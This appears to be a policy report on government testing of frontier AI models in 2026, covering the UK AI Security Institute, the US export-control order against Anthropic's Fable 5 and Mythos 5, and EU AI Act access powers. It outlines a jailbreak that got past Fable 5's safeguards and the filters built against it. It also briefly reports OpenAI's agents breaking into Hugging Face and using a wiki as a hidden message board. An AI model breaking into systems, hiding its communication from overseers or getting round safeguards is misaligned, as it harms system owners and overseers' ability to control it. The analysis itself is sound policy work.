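The official gave two reasons for putting the United States first. The first was that American systems should be secure before developers shared the models with partners. This makes some sense for a model that is good at finding security flaws, but it justifies at most a short head start. Britain also has networks to protect, and a test by a friendly government's institute is much less risky than a public release.

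The other reason was "Because they're American companies", which explains why Washington has influence over the developers, but not why an American test should be enough for people in other countries whom the models will affect. The American tester also isn't clearly more independent. The institute's US counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department and is meant to be independent, but in November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that its staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

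Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called any national AI strategy that relied on the AI Security Institute for more than two years "unserious". McBride argued that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The October reversal suggests that McBride was too pessimistic about how soon Britain would lose its access. But the reasoning still holds, because the reversal does not stop Washington from making the same request again. Britain can sensibly keep funding the AI Security Institute as long as it does not count on receiving every new model on time.

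Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who led the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal, called Anthropic's decision a "worrying precedent". He considers the institute more capable overall than its American counterpart. If he is right, the United States also loses when developers bypass the institute, because the more capable tester can't look for flaws in models Americans use.

Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on developers volunteering "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require testing for every model sold in Britain. But such a law would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which was initially available only to American organisations. If Washington told a company to wait, the law might also just delay the model's arrival in Britain. Mandatory testing would still be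 an improvement for widely sold models, because developers that refused it would lose their British customers.

Preston Byrne, a lawyer, suggested that Britain might get American software sooner if it were not "the global leader in censorship". British rules on online speech do not affect whether a model can break into a network, but when access is a favour, the country granting it can use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

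### The letter to the Prime Minister

The institute gave its strongest public warning in Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated November 29. The two directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

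The institute published an explanation of the subject, *Technical primer*, alongside the letter. AI agents already write code, run experiments and sometimes propose ideas, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. *Technical primer* notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. If it speeds up, new dangerous abilities could appear faster than evaluators can measure them.

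This kind of risk makes the institute more dependent on the developers' consent. Companies automate their research internally, often with models they have not released. A test shortly before release can measure what a model can do, but not how much research the company has already handed over to AI or how closely its staff check the results. The institute would need regular information from inside the company, which a developer could refuse as easily as it can withhold a model.

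Prime Minister Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be reached during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait that long. In the meantime, he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, so the testing remains voluntary.

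Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. This could be very valuable to a government with no evaluators of its own, and it would cost far less than building an institute. But the institute cannot share findings about a model it has not received, so a country relying on it in September 2026 would have had no advance warning about Mythos 5.1.

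## US export controls on chips and models

An export control is a legal limit on supplying goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. It binds the supplier, but it can also hurt researchers who buy no chips, because it affects which data centres have GPUs to rent and, since June 2026, whether a developer may answer a foreigner's prompts. That month, the US government used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. In September 2026 the White House asked but did not order developers to keep new models from British testers.

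### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI diffusion rule, which limited exports of advanced AI chips worldwide. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, explains the security worry, which is that cloud companies build data centers where power is cheap, and each new foreign site gives China another possible route to the chips.

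The rule sorted countries into three tiers, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists. The top tier contained the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Canada, Japan and ten of the EU's 27 members. The bottom tier contained Macau and 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and eight African countries. The middle tier contained the remaining countries, about 150 of them, including India, Singapore, Brazil and Ghana.

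Each middle-tier country could have imported chips equivalent to up to 49,901 H100s through 2027, according to CSIS figures reported by TrendForce. That is about nine times the size of Isambard-AI, but less than 3% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The cap was set in processing power, so it would have allowed fewer chips as chips became faster.

The export rules would hardly have affected a university in Ghana. An organisation in a middle-tier country could import up to 1,699 H100s without a licence if the seller notified the US government first, and 3DTested's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* adds that small orders did not count towards the national cap. That many GPUs would fill 212 eight-GPU servers and, running all year, supply nearly 15 million GPU-hours, almost twice the amount available through Britain's open access call. Few universities in the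 middle tier could afford even a fraction of those GPUs.

The exemption covered exports but not transfers within a country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, so a university could not have used it to buy chips from a local company that already had them.

The cap mattered more for large national programmes. The IndiaAI Mission's GPUs, for example, would have shared India's allowance with the country's commercial data centres. Large cloud companies could avoid national caps by getting approval as trusted operators with their own allowances, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. The bureau's rule would therefore have made it easier for researchers in the middle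 tier to rent from an approved foreign company than for their country to build a very large public machine.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, and the government never enforced it.

### What governs chips in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the earlier rule on November 19, 2026. The new rule has no worldwide caps. It keeps licence requirements for countries that the United States lists over security concerns, missile technology or arms embargoes, and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a high risk that chips will end up in other countries.

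| Where a university wants to install advanced chips | Diffusion rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | Rule since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Few limits | No licence based on the country |
| Ghana | National cap, with small orders exempt | No licence based on the country |
| Brazil or Singapore | National cap, with small orders exempt | Licence needed |
| China | Effectively barred | Licence needed |

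The US Commerce Department has reviewed exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case since January 2026, according to Compute Law Blog.

Ghana does better under the new rule, and Brazil and Singapore do worse. The exemption for small orders also seems to be gone. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule removes several of the old licence exceptions but keeps the one for chip manufacturing. A supplier would apparently need a licence to sell the University of São Paulo a single server of restricted chips, but an American cloud company could install thousands of the same chips in Brazil without one, provided the sale is reported. This gives Brazilian researchers another reason to rent chips from an American company, which the US government can regulate directly.

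The rule also covers rented computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, in any country, that will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s at roughly 15,800 each. A researcher in Beijing renting eight GPUs in Malaysia is far below it. But data centres must now investigate who owns their customers, and some may find it simpler to turn away small Chinese customers.

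### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered it by letter to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes this as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

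The order did not cover Americans, but they had also lost access to both models by midnight. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where someone is and a bank card shows which bank issued it, but neither shows citizenship. Anthropic therefore could not reliably determine that the order barred a Canadian student in Boston but not an American tourist in Toronto. Many people also use its models through another company's software, so Anthropic may not know who they are.

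The Commerce Department threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Because a mistake could have led to prosecution, shutting out everyone was the only safe way to comply.

Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, thinks the real aim was to block Americans as well. "The administration used the legal tool of export controls", he told Scientific American in *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model*. The outcome gives his view some support, because Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale by improving a filter that applies to every user and did not announce any nationality checks.

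### The security case and Anthropic's objections

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern obtaining the models (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). The immediate cause was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could help make a cyber weapon work. He also said the administration used export controls only after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

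*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) gives an export lawyer's case for acting quickly. If officials believed that foreigners could use the jailbreak to unlock hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. The argument is serious because, by Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from reaching those abilities. Someone got past the safeguards within days of the launch, and officials could not know what else would get through.

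Anthropic agreed that there was a way around the safeguards, but not that it was dangerous. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. This turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, and when Anthropic tested less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same ones. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model the company tried could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. Since a Chinese model already has this ability, keeping Canadians away from Fable 5 does not deprive China of it.

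Anthropic had also set its filters to block many harmless requests, so that someone who got slightly past them would still find nothing dangerous. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. It also objected to the procedure because the letter did not explain the concern and the government had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a clear, fair process based on technical facts.

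Anthropic has the better argument about this jailbreak. Its comparisons are specific and other laboratories could repeat them, although it ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. It is harder to say whether officials should have waited on June 12, when they knew less. But neither side's technical argument supports sorting users by nationality. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and a hospital in Denmark is no more likely than one in Ohio to help Russian military intelligence.

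The order also raised suspicions of political motives. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order. However, two weeks later OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government's concern evidently went beyond Anthropic, although OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order after its own.

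### How access returned

On June 26, Lutnick "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for a partial release (Zimmermann 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). More than 100 trusted American companies and institutions, many of them in the Fortune 500, could use Mythos 5 again.

Lutnick's new letter named these organisations in an annex and dropped the licence requirement for them and their foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Access now depended more on a user's employer than on their nationality. An Indian engineer at an American company named in the annex could use Mythos 5 but would lose access by moving to a university in Delhi, much as a Kenyan student loses access to NAIRR by returning home.

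Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over giving Mythos 5 to its foreign partners. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". However, no statute required a developer to get approval for a new model.

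American evaluators had more support after the dispute than before it. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to important new models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. It made no such promise to foreign governments.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

American export law has long treated some disclosures inside the country as exports. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled source code to an Iranian colleague in the same office, that counts as an export to Iran. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that such a "deemed export" requires a release of technology or source code to a foreign person. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign.

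This idea fits an Anthropic employee who works directly with a model's weights. It fits an ordinary user much less well, because the user sends prompts and gets answers without seeing the weights or code. The Commerce Department concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. It took a similar view of software that foreigners used on an American server without downloading it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

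One possible reply is that selling access to a model gives away some of the technology, because a rival laboratory can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules do not treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export.

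Rozenshtein also considers the argument that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed for, say, a cyberattack tool. This would be a reason to block dangerous answers, but the Commerce Department restricted the whole of both models.

The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users from specified countries, but applied the restriction to foreigners from all countries. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers doubted whether existing law covered it. Even so, Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible on its face. One company sued on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later. Commerce can still send any developer a similar letter, confidentially and with immediate effect.

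### Safety teams and interrupted research

Developers' safety teams employ many foreigners, who may need access to model weights. Rozenshtein points out that even a control on weights alone, which would not affect ordinary users, could bar some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lasting controls would also make it harder to recruit from abroad.

The size of the effect is uncertain. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a forum post that its author describes as low-confidence, cites estimates that 30% to 70% of Anthropic's employees are foreign, and Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that Mythos made research 1.55 times as fast. A researcher who lost all of that speedup for the 12 working days between the order and July 1 would have lost about four days' work. The real loss was probably smaller, since the older Opus 4.8 was still available. Under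 a permanent ban, the same estimate implies that each excluded researcher would lose up to a third of their output.

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few outside studies of it could have been far along, and the main harm was a delay of nearly three weeks. Published complaints came mostly from people in cybersecurity and were about work that might suffer, rather than experiments that people had abandoned. Scientific American gave the example of Mozilla, which had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that the restrictions could slow down the people who fix such flaws.

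The administration's actions also risked discouraging independent assessment. Anthropic had brought in an experienced bug hunter, who had advised the Defense Department, to examine Amazon's findings. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that the administration then portrayed this researcher as a "radical Democrat", and describes fears that the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research.

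Foreign official testers lost access too. The order applied to the UK AI Security Institute even though it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also lost access. When Anthropic described tests of the improved safeguards, the only government testers it named were American. A second assessment from the UK institute would have been useful because the US government was a party to the dispute.

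### Could researchers have an exemption?

American export law exempts fundamental research, but the exemption covers findings that researchers intend to publish, not a company's secret technology that they use in their work. Protecting access to a controlled model would therefore need a new rule.

Lutnick's letter of June 26 is a good starting point for a permanent list of exempt organisations. It exempted organisations together with their foreign employees, so nobody had to check a user's nationality before each prompt. A permanent list could include universities, research non-profits and AI safety institutes in other countries, which would suit a laboratory where students of several nationalities share one API account. Greenberg Traurig's advice to companies suggests that without such an exemption, an employer might have to trace every tool that could pass a foreign national's request to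 a controlled model.

The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This objection is sound for software that people can copy, but not for a closed model. Anthropic turned off Fable 5 worldwide in less than seven hours. It could turn a model back on for approved users, record how they use it and close any accounts that look suspicious.

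In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, Lambert proposed something similar for a different problem, Anthropic's own limits on using Fable 5 for AI research. Lambert wanted Anthropic to give academics and non-profit staff the model without its safeguards after checking their identities.

It is harder to decide how much access each researcher should get. A foreign intelligence service could recruit a student or steal a password. Safety researchers also often test safeguards by trying to get dangerous answers, which is what the government wants to prevent. Amazon's researchers were running such tests when they caused the alarm.

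Two levels of exemption would solve much of the problem. Any listed institution could use the model with its filters on, which would be enough for many outside studies and give a spy little help. Only a few bodies with secure facilities, such as the British institute, could use it with the filters off. Independent researchers and new groups would still struggle to get on the list, just as they struggle to get access to public supercomputers.

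The government would have to write the list before it was needed. The Commerce Department took two weeks to produce its first annex in June, and the annex named only American organisations. If the department could remove names at will, researchers in a country in a dispute with the US government could lose their exemption just when they needed it. Congress could reduce that risk by putting the exemption in a statute and requiring the department to give reasons for removing anyone.

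## The European Union: legal powers and late access

Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, the European Commission (the EU's executive) can order a developer to open a model to official testers. It exercises this power through its AI Office. Britain's AI Security Institute can only request access, yet in 2026 it was testing Anthropic's strongest hacking models months before any EU body was.

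### What the AI Office can demand

The Act has a chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Every developer that offers one in the EU must document the model's training and testing. If a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks or loss of human control, its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

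The AI Office can ask a developer for documents. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, also lets it evaluate the developer's model when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult a board of member states. It can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and must give its reasons and a deadline.

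The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what that access can include. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can set a minimum speed, so a developer cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to test on. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the Commission's queries. This makes it harder for the developer to prepare for the test questions, one of the problems with audits that worried Casper and colleagues.

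A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the same limits apply to false or misleading answers to a request for information. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the EU.

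On paper, these powers go further than the British institute's. The AI Act requires documentation of a model's training methods and what its designers optimised it for, so the AI Office could demand the kind of training information that Järviniemi and colleagues lacked when they studied Mythos 5.

### When enforcement began

Developers' duties started in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone until August 2, 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act in 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that the rules for high-risk uses of AI will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028. The amendments did not change Article 92 or the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

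Enforcement starts later, in August 2027, for models already on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This exception matters little for frontier models, since developers replace them within months.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received requests, but most had not been in informal contact with the office, according to Cornelißen. The Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic was among them.

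The duty to report incidents has had some effect. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, a lead European Parliament negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on a different incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. But the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, asked about OpenAI's agents on September 11, said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

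### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The requirement for developers to bring in outside evaluators is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, not in the Act. The Code is a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed it.

Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must test a model with systemic risk internally and also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it. The developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. It can also do so if it looked for qualified evaluators early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

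The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it lets shortages of money and computing power weaken the rule. A European university group that cannot get enough practice on frontier models will not become qualified, and the developer can then say that it found nobody suitable. The developer also chooses among those who do qualify, so a government institute or academic group has no right to take part.

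### Models that are not on the European market

The AI Act is weakest before a model's release, when the British institute's tests are most useful. The Act covers developers from any country if they place a general-purpose model on the EU market. But its definition of such a model, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

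Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, gave this as the reason the EU had been sidelined over the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The law firm CMS took a similar view in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, concluding that Anthropic could probably rely on the research exception if it needed to. CMS found it unclear whether the Act would cover a model that was blocked in Europe but used to hack European systems.

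The Commission could interpret "placing on the market" more widely. Under its guidelines, the term includes even a developer's internal use of a model if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. This could cover the unreleased models that developers use to automate their research. But a developer could reply that its engineers would have managed without them, and the AI Office would need inside information to disprove this.

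Regnier also argued in April that the Code obliged Anthropic to address risks from a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026). Even if that is right, requiring Anthropic to assess its own model does not give the Commission access to it.

The EU had a much better legal case for access to Mythos 5. It has the same underlying model as Fable 5, which Anthropic sells in Europe, and Article 92 applies to models rather than to the products built on them. From August 2, the AI Office could have asked to evaluate Fable 5 with its safeguards off, which would have given it something very close to Mythos 5. Anthropic might have contested the request, but the Commission lists hacking among the systemic risks that the Act covers. The argument would not have worked for Mythos Preview, and it would work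 for Mythos 5.1 only if Anthropic also offered some version of that model in Europe.

### How ENISA got Mythos 5

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about it. Only Germany's said it was in talks with the company, and the agency had not been able to test the model. Britain's institute published its test results the same month.

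OpenAI cooperated with the EU sooner than Anthropic, offering the Commission its GPT-5.5-Cyber model in May, nearly three months before the AI Office had the power to demand it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Anthropic had by then held four or five meetings with the Commission without agreeing to give access. Regnier would not say whether the Commission had formally asked for Mythos. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports him saying that after August the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed".

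At the end of May, Anthropic agreed to let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, join its programme for selected organisations. ENISA would be the first EU body with access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the two sides had not yet agreed on how ENISA would keep the model secure when the US government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models on June 12.

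ENISA seems to have lost a promise of access through that order, rather than access itself. On July 1 the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Some accounts, including the summary of *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026), say the order cut ENISA off.

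ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September 10, three months after the model's release to selected partners. It did not have Mythos 5.1, which had come out nine days earlier, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

| Model and release date in 2026 | Britain's institute | EU bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Published results in April | No working access by July 1 |
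| Claude Mythos 5, June 9 | Was testing it in July | ENISA was testing it by September 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1 | None before release; used it in a study published in October | Still closed to ENISA on September 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Tested it before release | ENISA had access by September 10 |

It is hard to tell whether the new legal powers helped. ENISA got Mythos 5 less than six weeks after they took effect, and a company that expects a binding request has a reason to agree first. But Anthropic had made its offer in May, before the Commission could compel anyone, and had been negotiating with Washington over foreign partners since the export order ended. Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He did not mention a decision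 under Article 92, which the Commission, not ENISA, would make.

### Washington's permission

Several news organisations reported in May that the EU needed American approval for access to Mythos. A Bloomberg story in the Miami Herald, *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, cites an unnamed source who thought any final decision would probably require US approval. MEXC's *EU Seeks U.S. Talks Over AI Safety as Anthropic Plans Mythos Rollout* (2026) relays a CNBC report in which a source said Anthropic had told EU officials to seek permission from the US government. The same source said the White House was worried about sharing Mythos with foreign governments in general and had no particular objection to the EU.

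These reports rely on anonymous sources, and neither Anthropic nor the White House seems to have confirmed them publicly. They are still credible because the White House had recently rejected Anthropic's plan to give Mythos to several dozen more organisations, and in September it asked developers to make British testers wait. If the reports are right, the US government was deciding which governments could test an American model at least two weeks before it used export controls to do so.

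The AI Act would not necessarily have changed that. If the AI Office demanded access to a model and the Commerce Department forbade the developer to provide it, the developer could not obey both. The Commission can fine the developer or remove the model from the European market, but in June the Commerce Department threatened criminal charges. Most executives would accept a fine to avoid prison, so the American order would probably prevail, at least until the two governments reached an agreement. European law is more useful when the developer is merely reluctant, because the threat of losing EU sales can then outweigh the inconvenience of being tested.

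The think tank CEPS (June 2026) argues that the AI Act cannot guarantee European jurisdiction over Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Italy banned DeepSeek's app in 2025, but anyone could still download the weights. European researchers can therefore study such a model without the company's permission. The AI Office would find it much harder to get records of how DeepSeek trained it.

### Forty people and thirty companies

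The AI Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A month later, The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. Both unit figures are far below the British institute's technical staff of more than 100.

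The British staff can also spend more of their time on testing, because the AI Office has to read the replies from more than 30 companies, handle complaints and whistleblower tips, and enforce the Act's bans on certain uses of AI. If the whole safety unit worked only on those replies, it would have little more than one person for each company. That person might have to judge a developer's claims about biology, hacking and deceptive behaviour, which are separate specialities.

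Recruitment has been slow. The Decoder blames rigid pay scales and a hiring process that takes so many months that candidates accept other jobs, while the British institute can pay above standard civil service rates. Computing power is probably less of a constraint, because the EU co-funds the EuroHPC supercomputers and developers that provide API access run the models on their own machines. However, the Commission's regulation does not specify who pays for that computing time, and a long test of an AI agent can be expensive.

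A new scientific panel of 60 independent experts can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The Office's lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so at least one important position is open to researchers working outside the EU. But part-time advisers cannot replace engineers who run tests every day, and the panel had only just held its first meeting when enforcement began.

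### What European academics gained

After ENISA gained access, a doctoral student in Warsaw could still use only what Anthropic sold to the public. The AI Act gives researchers no right to test a model. Its main benefit to them so far is that developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training.

An academic can get much deeper access if the Commission appoints them as an independent expert for an evaluation. The Commission can choose experts from its scientific panel, or issue a public call and draw up a standing list. Before appointing anyone, it considers their ties to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months, and whether they can keep the developer's secrets. This may be a problem for researchers who have relied on company grants. The Commission would also choose the question to be studied, and the expert could not freely publish what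 they learned about the model.

The Code of Practice provides for access that is closer to ordinary research. After a release, signatories must give an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model with systemic risk, to its chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their selection criteria and may not retaliate against evaluators who publish responsibly. This could greatly benefit a European group with no money for API bills. But the developer decides which groups to admit and how many are adequate, and the Code again exempts models that are no riskier than earlier ones.

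### A right of access like Article 40

The EU already has a law that lets researchers study a company's product without the company choosing them. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers who want internal data apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves the application, it sends the platform a request, which the platform must answer. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets, but it must propose another way of providing the data, and the regulator makes the final decision.

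A similar right for AI models would have to cover more than data. A platform can hand over a set of records once, but a researcher studying a model needs to query it thousands of times, sometimes fine-tune it, and know that the developer will not replace it during the study. All of this uses the developer's computing power, so the law would have to specify who pays. The cost need not be large. If each project cost $10,000, which is what 2,000 runs of an AI agent might cost, 500 projects a year would cost $5 million, and several developers could share that.

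Security would be harder to arrange. Leaked platform data can expose people's private lives, and a leaked password for a model without safeguards could help someone attack a hospital. Most projects would need only larger quotas and visible reasoning, and the regulator could restrict models without safeguards to secure facilities, as with an exemption from export controls. Applicants would also need vetting. The AI Office is the obvious choice for this, but its present staff could not handle hundreds of applications a year.

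The law would also need to give researchers access quickly. Under the Digital Services Act, researchers could not apply for internal platform data until October 2025, three years after the Act became law, because the Commission first had to write detailed rules. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after 84 days. If getting access took several months, researchers would mostly receive models that developers had already replaced, unless the approval covered a researcher's project and carried over to each new model.

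Platforms have resisted even the simpler parts of Article 40. In December 2025 the Commission fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. AI developers might resist too, but if they could be fined for refusing a vetted researcher, refusal would at least cost them money. At present, a researcher whose application to a developer fails can only apply again.

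Article 40 requires the research to concern risks in the EU, but does not require the researcher to live there. A university group in Nairobi could therefore apply to study how a platform spreads false medical advice in Europe, though not how it does so in Kenya. The same wording would let such a group study more if it applied to AI models, because developers mostly sell the same model everywhere. If the Nairobi group found that a model gives dangerous instructions when asked in Swahili, that would also be a risk in Europe, where a user could type the same question.

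## The international network of institutes and its smaller members

Kenya's government helps test AI models in Swahili. Kenya belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded the group in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain then became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

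Members compare methods and run joint tests. Membership does not guarantee access to any developer's models, and Britain's institute lost early access in September 2026 even though it coordinated the network.

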